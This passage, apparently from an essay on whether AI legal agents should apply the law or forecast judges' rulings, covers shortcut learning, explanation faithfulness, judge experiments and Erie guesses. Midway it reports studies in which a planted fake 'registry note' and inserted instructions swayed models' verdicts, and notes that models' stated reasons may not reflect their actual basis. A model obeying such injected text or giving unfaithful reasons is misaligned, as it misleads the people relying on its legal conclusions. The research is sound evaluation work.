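| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When Bench-Capon ran the harder test, his networks scored between 72 and 77 percent. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored higher, so his were probably applying some of those four loosely as well.

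Suppose a 40-year-old woman lives in the UK, has paid all five contributions, has £1,000 in savings, and has a husband who is an in-patient 20 miles away. She is ineligible under the rule because she is 20 years too young, but a network that ignores age would approve her. Bench-Capon estimates that only 12 or 13 of the 2,400 applicants fail on age and meet the four conditions that the network applies. Getting all of them wrong would add about half a percentage point to the network's error rate, which a tester looking at overall accuracy would not notice.

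Suppose a newspaper article about the benefit leads younger spouses to apply, and 300 of the next 1,000 applicants are like her. The network approves them all, and its accuracy drops to about 69 percent although the rule hasn't changed. A follower of Holmes would also count these approvals as errors, because the benefit office in this invented world always applies the rule, so each approval is a wrong forecast of the office's decision.

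### Testing one condition at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and turned Bench-Capon's probes into test sets. In one set, age and sex are the only features relevant to the rule that vary, so the age condition alone settles each case. In another, only the distance and the type of patient matter. They also trained the networks on two kinds of data, either ordinary applicants or a set in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The table gives the average accuracy of their simplest network over 50 runs.

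| Training data | Ordinary test | One condition fails | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary applicants | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary applicants | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 applicants, one condition fails | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 applicants, one condition fails | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

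Half the applicants in the distance test qualify, so approving everyone would score 50 percent, almost exactly what the first network scored. On the age test, the network scored below the 57.5 percent that refusing everyone would score.

Twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little with the two hard conditions. Changing which applicants the network trained on helped far more. The network in the third row had learned the rule much better than the one in the first row but scored three points lower on the ordinary test, so a developer who chose between them by ordinary accuracy would pick the network that had learned the rule less well.

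When Steging and colleagues reduced the law to its age and distance conditions, the networks learned both almost perfectly. In the full version, the other four conditions had let them do well without learning these two.

The same thing happened with real legal rules. Steging and colleagues expressed the Dutch Civil Code's test for when someone must repair damage he has caused as a rule over ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of the possible cases, scored 98 to 99 percent on an ordinary test. One requirement is that the act be attributable to the person, for instance because he was at fault. On cases where only this requirement failed, the deepest network should have output 0 for "no duty to repair", but its average output was 0.875. The problem was hard to see in its overall score, partly because the requirement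 is met in seven eighths of the cases in the test set for this requirement.

These are artificial cases with sharp conditions, which makes them easier than most law. Bench-Capon acknowledged this and reported broadly the same results when he blurred the conditions. He also considered whether real cases would cause less trouble, since people seldom claim a benefit they have no chance of getting. Real refusals might therefore often result from failing a single condition, as in the more useful training data. But that depends on claimants understanding the conditions, and a developer who doesn't know the rule can't tell which sort of data she has.

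### Telltale phrases in Employment Tribunal decisions

Researchers working with real judgments don't have a program that states the rule, so they have to look for shortcuts directly. Strasbourg classifiers relied on shortcuts such as the word "represented". In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such shortcuts on predictions of rulings by the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers.

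The researchers collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments and trained models to predict whether each claim won, lost or ended in some other way, such as an order for more evidence. The models received a few words describing the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a short summary of the facts. Language models had extracted both from the finished judgment. They were told to leave the outcome out of the summaries, but a summary of a judgment can still contain clues to it.

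One of the best models counted three-word phrases and weighted the 5,000 most common. Watson and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a language model, to mark the phrases that revealed the result, without showing it the weights or the outcomes. It marked 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The researchers tested the phrase-counting model with and without those phrases and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

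| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 marked phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 removed from the test cases | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Law PhD students given the same text | about 51 |

With only 4 percent of the phrases, the model did better than the PhD students, who specialized in employment law. Watson and colleagues do not take this as a sign of better legal reasoning. Annotators had found revealing language in about a quarter of the test claims, and nearly all the trained classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest.

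Yet removing the 200 phrases before training lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that finished judgments are still usable if researchers check them for leaks. That seems right for these phrases, but the result does not show that the remaining 61.62 points come from facts available before the ruling. A summary can also reveal the outcome by what it includes, as the facts section of a Strasbourg judgment can.

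The list of phrases is also rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73 percent. DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53 percent. One heavily weighted phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is close to the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, and a worker could write it on the claim form before any hearing. If a model learns that these claims often succeed at the tribunal, a forecaster could legitimately use that pattern.

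### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

If a language model refuses the 40-year-old's claim and writes that she is under 60, an official can check that reason against the rule. But the model might have refused her for another reason and then written a suitable justification. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by changing the fact or rule that the explanation relies on and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Bench-Capon varied the applicant's age.

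*JPO* (2026) presents a method of training models to predict criminal judgments. To test it, lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases so that the outcome should change. The original model's answer changed as the law required in 43 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 83 percent with the new method. The training used explanations written by another model that had seen the correct judgment, and in early experiments that model reasoned backward from it. When the researchers deliberately trained on such explanations, the final figure was only 60 percent. These tests measure how much a model's answers depend on the decisive fact, but they don't establish that it reached those answers by the reasoning it wrote down.

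A model that changes its answer whenever anything changes would also pass this kind of test, so researchers need cases where the answer should stay the same. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, ran both kinds of test on Chinese criminal cases. When they changed a legally relevant fact, GPT-5.2 changed its list of applicable statutes 74 percent of the time. When they added irrelevant or misleading material, such as an inapplicable statute or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, the list stayed the same only 6 percent of the time. The scoring was strict, since adding or dropping a single statute counted as a change. Chen and colleagues were also promoting their own system, which checks the facts against formal versions of the statutes. It did better on both tests, but its list stayed the same only 26 percent of the time when they added irrelevant or misleading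 material.

Some of this instability is not caused by the edits. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 questions from real disputes and found that the models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again. Anyone running an altered-fact test therefore needs to know how often the answer changes when the facts stay the same.

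Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the legal authority a model cites affects its verdict. They told seven open models to name the authority they relied on, then swapped that authority while keeping the facts the same. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. This is an obvious problem under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but a much less obvious one under Article 3, which prohibits degrading treatment. A model that relies on the cited article should often give different verdicts under the two.

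The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. Changing the article in the first pair of Strasbourg articles changed the verdict of the six smaller models only 31 to 59 percent of the time, while merely rewording the question changed it 14 to 23 percent of the time. An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the two correct answers differed. They had 12 such cases per model for confidentiality agreements, where the authority was a contractual duty, and the answer changed in 50 to 67 percent of them. In at least a third of these cases, then, a model gave the same answer to two questions whose correct answers were opposite.

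They also planted a false "registry note" in the case facts with an instruction to find a violation. Five models then found a violation in 73 to 96 percent of cases. The researchers emphasize this figure, but it includes cases where the models would have found a violation anyway. The note changed the models' earlier verdicts in 19 to 41 percent of cases, which is a better measure of its influence.

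These figures are imprecise because most tests used only 30 cases per model. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so stronger commercial models may do better, but size alone may not help. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models sources on European Union law with subtle alterations, such as a changed effective date, and allowed the models to disregard anything misleading. The models often relied on the altered sources, and the larger ones were more susceptible.

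*RFEval* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found unfaithful reasoning less often in law than in mathematics and code. This could mean that models rely more on their stated reasons in legal questions, but an answer that does not follow from those reasons may also be harder to detect in law, where an argument can often support more than one conclusion.

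### Cases that a user chooses

An ordinary test set contains each kind of case about as often as it occurs, but an agent's users may choose which cases to submit. Suppose a dishonest clerk wants to pay her friends and finds that an agent handling hospital-visit claims approves people who are too young. She will submit more of them. Such applicants, 12 or 13 of the 2,400 in an ordinary test set, could then become most of the ineligible applicants the agent receives, and its 99 percent score would be almost no evidence of how it treats them.

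Testing each condition separately would reveal the gap before the agent is in use. Someone has to know the conditions to write those tests, so a developer who builds an agent to predict rulings still needs doctrinal reasoning to check it. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to write pairs of criminal cases, one guilty and one innocent, that differ in a single element of the offense. The instructions to the model still have to supply the legal doctrine and name the element to change.

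When a rule is open to interpretation, the tests can cover only its clear cases. For the park rule, a tester could check that the agent turns back a silent electric car and lets a squeaking pram through, which would show that it doesn't use noise to decide what counts as a vehicle. She couldn't check its decision on the pharmacy's scooter, because that case has no agreed answer.

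## An experiment in which judges left the rule

Bench-Capon's invented benefit office always applied the rule, but real judges sometimes depart from a rule, and an agent then has to choose between the rule and the forecast of the judge's ruling. Court records seldom show how often judges depart from a rule, because each case has its own facts and usually one ruling. To measure this, researchers have fixed the legal answer to a case, given the case to many judges, and counted how many reached that answer.

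### Which state's law governs a car crash

In one such case, a driver gives a friend a lift, and the friend is hurt when the car crashes. Both live in one of two states, Kansas or Nebraska, and the crash happens in the other. One of these states caps the damages an injured passenger can recover, while the other allows full compensation. A judge in a third state must decide which law to apply. Lawyers call this a choice-of-law question, and each state has its own method of answering it.

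Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, told some judges that they sat in Wyoming and others that they sat in South Dakota. Wyoming keeps an old rule, *lex loci delicti* ("the law of the place of the wrong"), under which a court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a more modern standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. To identify that state, they weigh where the accident happened, where the parties live and where the parties' relationship is centered.

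| Court sits in | Crash in | Both friends live in | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

In Wyoming, a judge needs to know only where the car crashed. In South Dakota, the usual reasoning favors the law of the state where both people live, because the state where two visitors crashed has little stake in how much one pays the other. That is the better argument, but a lawyer could reasonably argue for the law of the crash state, since the place of injury also counts under the standard.

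### What 61 federal judges did

Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes. They varied the court, the location of the crash, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. That made eight versions of the case, and seven or eight judges decided each one. They registered their plan in advance, which keeps researchers from choosing their hypotheses after they see the results.

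Klerman and Spamann report that about 77 percent of the judges in Wyoming followed the rule, and that fewer than half of those in South Dakota reached the answer that the standard supports. In a summary for a conflict-of-laws blog, Spamann and Klerman (2023) call it somewhat surprising that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to decide by the old rule.

Together, the two results show that the applicable law had little effect on the rulings. If every judge had followed the law, all of those in Wyoming and none of those in South Dakota would have applied the law of the crash state. Instead, 77 percent of the judges in Wyoming and more than half of those in South Dakota applied it, assuming that every judge chose one of the two laws. Changing the legal test therefore shifted that share by less than 27 percentage points, compared with 100 under full compliance.

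The sympathetic facts made no detectable difference, but the amount of money at stake may have. Klerman and Spamann write in a 2021 draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. In a later summary, they mention some bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

With about 30 judges in each state, these percentages are rough. The 2021 draft found "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but the published article finds "at best weak evidence" of this or of any influence of law. Even so, about seven of the 30 or so judges in Wyoming departed from a rule that a law student could easily apply.

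### The same case for language models

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School gave the case to language models, instructing each to act as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models departed from the law, as the judges had.

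Posner described the comparison in a public lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules without a mistake. *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a post on the personal blog Lawtee Blog, puts GPT-5's accuracy at 100 percent and the judges' at 52 percent.

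That 52 percent is hard to reconcile with the original experiment. If half the judges sat in each state and 77 percent of those in Wyoming followed the rule, an overall rate of 52 percent means only about 27 percent followed the standard in South Dakota. A gap of 50 points between two groups of 30 would be strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, and Klerman and Spamann did not find strong evidence of that. The two teams probably counted some answers differently. On either count, at least a large minority of the judges departed from the law.

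The perfect score also covers only the four legal questions in the table, each with two possible answers. There are eight versions because the parties' sympathy also varies, but that is legally irrelevant. Asking GPT-5 repeatedly shows that it is consistent, but it is still one decision-maker, compared with 61 judges. Klerman and Spamann had a draft online by 2019, so either model's training data may have included a discussion of the case. A model that had memorized the answers would also score 100 percent.

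Memorization is a less likely explanation of the general pattern because an older model behaved similarly on a different case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case, which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had adapted from a real tribunal appeal for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. GPT-4o could have memorized that case too, but memorizing the published results would have led it to copy the human judges, and it did not. Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide the appeal, and varied the defendant's personal characteristics and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision.

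The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors in a survey predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' rates of affirming the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. If that means percentage points, the difference is about seven of the 16 or so judges who considered each defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done on the same test. Posner and Saran then rewrote their prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success.

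Spamann and Klöhn also read the judges' written reasons. None mentioned the defendant's characteristics. They discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy. Someone who read only those opinions would conclude that the judges had based their decisions on the law. Posner suggested in his lecture that language models are formalists, meaning that they apply legal rules strictly and give no weight to sympathy, because they learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which leaves out part of what influenced the judges.

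### Forecasting these judges

A forecaster trained on the 61 rulings could learn to predict the law of the crash state whichever court had the case, which a lawyer would find odd. If it always did so, it would be right about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and more than half the time in South Dakota, or at least 63 percent overall. GPT-5 would be a much worse forecaster. If it always gives the legally correct answer, and the judges gave that answer 52 percent of the time, it would match a randomly chosen judge's ruling 52 percent of the time, about as often as a coin flip would.

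So the better forecaster takes no account of which state's legal test applies. Bench-Capon's networks made wrong forecasts when they left out a condition, but here a network that leaves one out forecasts well because many judges ignored it too, so no test of forecasting accuracy would reveal the omission as a fault.

Suppose the driver's insurer uses an AI agent to work out what the company owes, and the case would come before a South Dakota court. The passenger's losses are $600,000, and the state with the cap limits recovery to $250,000 (both figures are invented). Suppose also that 60 percent of judges would apply the crash state's law.

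| Where the friends crashed | Owed under the standard | Predicted ruling | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the state with the cap (both live in the other) | $600,000 | $250,000 | $390,000 |
| In the state without a cap (both live in the other) | $250,000 | $600,000 | $460,000 |

In the first row, an agent that acts on the predicted ruling treats $250,000 as the whole debt and withholds $350,000 that the passenger is entitled to on the better reading of the law. In the second, it pays $350,000 more than the company owes. The judges' lean toward full compensation would change the odds, and a strong enough lean would make the forecast in the first row legally correct, though for a reason not found in any statute or precedent.

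Wyoming is easier because most judges there followed the rule, so an agent with a threshold of one half would give the same answer as a lawyer. But about 23 percent of them departed from the rule. That exceeds the 20 percent limit of the stricter agent from the park example, so that agent would not rely on one of the clearest rules in the field.

The forecasting agent makes no factual mistake. If its principal asks what a South Dakota judge will probably award, $250,000 is the right answer, and the company may lawfully use it in settlement talks. An agreement at $390,000 breaks no law. The agent goes wrong when it reports the forecast as the debt. A claims manager who asks "How much do we owe the passenger?" and hears "$250,000" has learned the likely result of a trial, but may sincerely believe that paying it discharges the company's legal obligation. The agent that reasons from the standard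 tells her $600,000, and can add that many judges would award less. She can still decide to bargain, but she knows that the passenger has a good legal claim to the money they are bargaining over.

Widespread use of forecasts would also keep the judges' mistakes from being corrected. If her agent forecasts the same ruling, the passenger may settle for less than she is owed, and no appeal court will hear that trial judges have been applying the wrong test.

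The gap between judges and models may narrow if judges start consulting the models. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that a majority of federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. If judges came to depart from the rule less often, a forecaster trained on earlier rulings would predict too many departures.

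### The case for the judges

Calling a judge's decision an "error" here assumes that the law had one correct answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran follow the original experiment in using the word for any departure from the law, but they concede that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. In South Dakota the experimenters treated one answer as correct, though a judge who thought the place of the injury mattered more was not obviously breaking the law. Much of this is what Hart called the open texture of law. The objection has far less force in Wyoming, where the rule gives a judge nothing to weigh.

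The setting was also artificial. The judges had less than an hour, no clerks to research the question and no lawyers in the room to correct them, and many of them had probably not decided a choice-of-law question for years. A real Wyoming court would probably get the rule right more than 77 percent of the time, so 23 percent shouldn't be treated as the real error rate. But this doesn't support having the agent follow forecasts. If judges depart from the rule because they are rushed, an agent has no reason to imitate them.

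A better defense of the judges is that law sometimes improves when judges leave a rule, as it did in the car cases. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a New York woman was hurt as a passenger when a friend's car crashed in Ontario, where the law barred her from suing the driver. The settled rule was to apply the law of the crash site, but New York's highest court applied New York law because both friends lived there and had begun their trip there. Most American states have since given up the old rule. In 1962, a forecaster who foresaw the change would have served the passenger better than a lawyer who reasoned from precedent, who would have told her she had no claim.

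But the New York court explained its departure in a published opinion, so later courts could follow, criticize or limit it, and from then on a lawyer working from precedent gave the new answer too. The war-crimes judges did not write that the defendant's identity had influenced them, and a consideration that no judge will put in an opinion cannot become a precedent. An agent that reasons from doctrine would adopt the first kind of departure as soon as the court published it and would never adopt the second. An agent trained on outcomes learns both and cannot tell them apart. This seems the most useful distinction the experiments offer, although it leaves the doctrinal agent behind the courts just before a change.

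Posner doubts that formalism is a virtue in a judge. In the lecture, he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges instead of trying to replicate them. An agent handling an insurance claim has a different job, however. South Dakota gives its judges, but not an insurer's software, the discretion to weigh one state's connection against another's. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic party has to sign her name and answer to an appeal court. An agent that bends the rule because it expects a judge to do so has no authority to bend it, and the person who loses by it may never find out. So the formalism that makes GPT-5 a questionable judge may be what a law-following agent needs, at least where the rule is clear.

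### Which judge will hear the case

The 61 judges disagreed with each other, so saying that "a judge" would award $250,000 also hides a choice. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested how much a forecast improves if it is specific to one judge. He used 18,937 rulings by French courts of appeal on where a child should live after the parents separate, a field he chose because judges have so much discretion in it. The Civil Code lists considerations such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but it sets no presumption and gives no method for weighing them.

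Zambrano trained 13 specialist models, each on the rulings of one presiding judge, and one general model on 11,975 rulings from the remaining judges. The general model had about 15 to 39 times as many examples as each specialist, but its F1 score was 82.63 percent, while the best specialist scored 92.85 percent. The specialists did not predict other judges' rulings well. He takes these results as support for legal realism.

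The comparison has some weaknesses. The features came from the text of the rulings, so this is outcome classification, and the text can reflect how a judge writes as well as how she decides. The best specialist's score also rests on a small test set, since even the most prolific of the 13 judges had only about 165 rulings for testing. Several judges are also hard to separate from their courts. One presided over 549 of the 598 rulings from Besançon, and another over 360 of the 372 from Saint-Denis in Réunion. A model of either judge is in effect a model of the local court, including the families who come before it and the lawyers who argue there.

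A forecast for a particular family depends on which judge or court hears the case. Suppose a father's agent estimates that one judge on the local court would rule against him with a probability of 0.3 and another with a probability of 0.8, and that the case is equally likely to go to either. The average is 0.55, so an agent with a threshold of one half advises him against his plan. If the court then assigns the first judge, the agent advises him to go ahead, much as a new appointment to the Supreme Court could reverse the advice to the drone company. An agent that reasoned from the Civil Code could not do much better at naming a single right answer, because the law in this field leaves the choice to the judge. But it could tell him that, and explain which considerations count.

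French law also limits what the agent could predict. Since March 2019, the code that governs the courts has prohibited anyone from reusing judges' names to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Zambrano stayed within the law by replacing each name with an ordinary French word before he linked it to any outcome. An agent advising the father could not use that method, because it would have to know which model represented the judge on his case. To obey the law in France, it would have to predict how an average judge would rule, even after the father learned who would preside.

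## When courts must predict other courts

French law bars forecasters from profiling individual judges, while American law requires some judges to predict what another court would decide. American law also forbids lower courts to act on certain predictions, even when nearly everyone expects them to come true. Supporters of having AI agents act on predicted rulings compare the agents to the judges who must predict, so it matters what evidence those judges may use.

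### The man beside the railroad track

One night in 1934, Harry Tompkins was walking along a path beside the Erie Railroad's tracks in Pennsylvania when something sticking out from a passing train hit him, and he lost an arm. He sued in a federal court in New York, since federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states. Pennsylvania's courts treated people who walked along the tracks as trespassers, to whom a railroad owed almost nothing. On such questions, federal courts applied "general law", a body of shared principles that each judge could work out independently, instead of following state judges. Under general law, the railroad owed Tompkins ordinary care. A jury awarded him $30,000.

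In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court set the award aside and ended this practice. Unless federal law governs a dispute, a federal court must apply state law as the state's legislature or highest court has declared it. Justice Louis Brandeis relied on Holmes, who had written in an earlier dissent that the state should have the last word on its own law. The Court later explained that it wanted to stop people from choosing between state and federal court to get a more favorable rule, and to prevent the resulting unequal treatment.

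*Erie* did not settle what a federal judge should do if the state's highest court has never addressed a question, or last addressed it in 1910. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin 2021) describes how the answer changed. At first the Supreme Court told federal judges to follow any state decision on the point, even one by a minor court. The contracts scholar Arthur Corbin objected that a federal court should "use its judicial brains, not a pair of scissors and a paste pot". By 1967 the Court was describing a federal court in this position as "in effect, sitting as a state court". The federal appeals courts take this to mean the state's highest court, so the judge has to decide the case as that court would today. Lawyers call the result an *Erie* guess. The legal scholar George Rutherglen has quipped that everyone rejects Holmes's prediction theory as an account of judging except when federal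 courts decide questions of state law.

A judge making an *Erie* guess starts with the decisions of the state's highest court. She may also consider that court's dicta (remarks not needed to decide a case), lower state court decisions, changes in the state's statutes, the law of other states, legal scholarship, and the Restatements, which are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute. In *Mason v. American Emery Wheel Works* (1957), a federal appeals court faced a 1928 Mississippi precedent that barred people injured by a defective product from suing a manufacturer with whom they had no contract. The federal judges predicted that Mississippi would drop the rule, based on the precedent's age, dicta in later Mississippi opinions, and the opposite trend in nearly every other state. Mississippi's supreme court dropped it in 1966.

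### A missing Monet

Gerda DeWeerth owned a Monet that disappeared in 1945 from her sister's house in Germany, where American soldiers had been staying. Edith Baldinger bought it in good faith from a New York gallery in 1957. DeWeerth learned in the early 1980s that Baldinger had it, asked for it back, and sued in a federal court in New York when Baldinger refused.

New York gave an owner three years to sue, and against a good-faith buyer the three years began only when the buyer refused to return the property. An owner who knew where her property was could not delay unreasonably before asking for it. No New York court had decided whether an owner who did not know had to search. The federal appeals court predicted in 1987 that New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, would require a diligent search, because this fit the existing ban on unreasonable delay and the general policy against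 stale claims. DeWeerth had made no real effort to find the painting after 1957, so she lost.

The federal judges could have asked the New York Court of Appeals, but chose not to because they thought the issue would not come up often enough. Four years later it came up in *Guggenheim Foundation v. Lubell*, when a museum sued for a missing Chagall. The Court of Appeals held that owners have no such duty and said that the federal court should not have imposed one. One of its reasons, which the federal judges could also have considered in 1987, was the governor's 1986 veto of a bill that would have made such claims against museums harder.

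DeWeerth asked the federal courts to reopen her case. In 1994 the appeals court refused, holding that a later, contrary state court ruling does not entitle a plaintiff under *Erie* to reopen a case closed years earlier. Baldinger kept the painting, although DeWeerth would probably have recovered it had she sued in a state court. The federal appeals judge Gregg Costa began his opinion with "Erie guesses are just that—guesses" when the same question later came before him.

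### How often the guesses fail

Nobody has a reliable error rate for *Erie* guesses in general, because most questions never return to the state court in the same form. Clerkin studied only the boldest type, in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. He found 97 of them between 1941 and the time of his study. State courts later confirmed 46, rejected 21, and had not ruled on the other 30. Confirmation took about eight years on average.

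The success rate is 69 percent if the untested guesses are left out and 47 percent if they count as failures. Clerkin prefers the lower figure because *Erie* is meant to make state and federal courts apply the same rule, and an untested guess leaves them applying different ones. The higher figure seems a fairer measure of how well federal judges forecast. In the 67 tested cases, the guesses matched the state court's next ruling 46 times, while following the old precedent would have matched it 21 times. The judges departed from precedent only where they expected a change, so these cases don't show that old precedents are usually unreliable.

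| Ground for expecting a change | Share of the 97 guesses using it | Share of those confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all other states have changed the rule | 40% | 49% |
| Later holdings of the same court are at odds with the rule | 39% | 55% |
| Lower state courts have moved away from it | 33% | 44% |
| The court's dicta cast doubt on it | 32% | 48% |
| The precedent is very old | 24% | 57% |
| The legislature has changed related statutes | 16% | 56% |
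| Particular justices have criticized the rule | 2% (two guesses) | one of two |

The last column counts untested guesses as unconfirmed, so a ground can score badly just because the issue never came up again. The differences are also small, given that the groups have 15 to 40 cases. Clerkin found that judges who gave more grounds were no more likely to be right.

A prediction that later comes true may still have been wrong when the judge made it. In 1973 a federal judge predicted that Ohio would stop letting a driver's own carelessness defeat certain claims over railroad-crossing accidents. The appeals court disagreed and reversed him. Ohio's highest court abandoned the doctrine ten years later, but only after the legislature had replaced it for negligence cases generally. Clerkin counts this as a confirmed prediction, although the appeals court may have been right about Ohio law in 1973.

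Other federal courts may rely on a wrong guess for years. In 2009 a federal appeals court predicted that Pennsylvania would adopt the newest Restatement's rules on defective products. The court kept applying that prediction until 2014, when Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to adopt those rules. Watkins (2015) argues in *Erie Denied* that federal courts also decide open questions about insurance coverage differently from state courts. Insurers use the same wording in many policies, so one mistaken guess can affect people who were never in court.

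Federal courts can avoid guessing how a state court would rule by certifying the question. Nearly every state lets a federal court send an unsettled question of state law to the state's highest court, which can answer or decline. For example, a Starbucks supervisor in California sued for pay for the few minutes he spent closing the store after clocking out each day. A federal trial judge ruled against him, assuming that California would ignore such small amounts of time, as federal wage law does. The appeals court sent the question to the California Supreme Court, which held in 2018 that Starbucks had to pay. Certification is slow, and state courts have limited time for other courts' questions, so federal judges still guess often. An AI agent cannot certify a question to any court. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), expect future agents to be able to consult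 lawyers in hard cases, but a lawyer's opinion is another forecast or argument and lacks the authority of the court's answer.

Some critics want federal courts to stop predicting changes in state law. In *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts’ “Erie Guessing”* (2025), a statement by the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, one of its lawyers argues that judges must apply the rulings a state's top court has made, without guessing how it might rule in a future case. That rule would have prevented the mistake about Pennsylvania, but federal courts would also have gotten state law wrong in the 46 cases where their predictions were confirmed.

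### Evidence a federal judge may not use

Someone who only wanted to forecast accurately would use any information that helped. But Stephen Sachs, a law professor at Harvard, points out that an *Erie* guess may not rest on a state justice being easily bribed. Suppose a railroad has bribed the justice who holds the deciding vote on a state's supreme court. The bribe is excellent evidence of how that court would rule. But a federal judge who decided for the railroad because of it would give the railroad the ruling it had paid for, without the corrupt justice having to vote.

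So the judge is predicting how the state court would decide if it did its job honestly and by its own methods, which may differ from hers. *Interpreting State Statutes in Federal Court* reviewed federal decisions and found that the lower federal courts generally read a state's statutes by that state's rules of interpretation. If the state's judges consult committee reports to interpret a statute, a federal judge should too, even if she distrusts such reports.

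The resulting test is close to asking which inputs to a Supreme Court forecast a judge could cite. A state court can write that every other state has abandoned a rule, that a new statute has undermined it, or that later decisions have left it without a purpose. A federal judge predicting the ruling in the park example would ignore the magistrate's crowded list, because a court cannot give its wish to finish early as a reason. The *Erie* guess is therefore much closer to doctrinal reasoning than its name suggests. The remaining difference is that the federal judge must use the state court's view of the law even where she thinks another view is better.

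### Precedents that everyone expects to fall

Federal judges must treat the US Supreme Court's precedents differently. In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), the Court held that investors could not sign away their right to sue under the Securities Act of 1933 by agreeing to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. Its later decisions on other statutes were far more favorable to arbitration. When investors who had lost money sued their broker, a federal appeals court concluded that these decisions had made *Wilko* obsolete and sent the claims to arbitration.

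The forecast proved correct in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), when the Supreme Court overruled *Wilko* by five votes to four and upheld the appeals court's result. But the Court said the appeals court should have applied *Wilko*, "leaving to this Court the prerogative of overruling its own decisions". The four dissenters agreed on that point and called the appeals court's approach an indefensible kind of judicial activism.

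The rule also applied in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), where the outcome was even easier to predict. In 1985 the Court had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. In a 1994 case about another school, five justices wrote that the 1985 decision should be reconsidered or overruled. The city then asked a trial judge to lift the ban, and the judge refused. The Supreme Court overruled its 1985 decision by five to four, but said the trial judge had been right to refuse because the five justices' published views had not changed the law. It added that lower courts should not conclude that newer decisions have overruled an older one "by implication".

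That same year, the Court unanimously overruled an antitrust precedent but said the lower court had been correct to follow it. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the lower court, had applied the precedent while describing its foundations as "moth-eaten".

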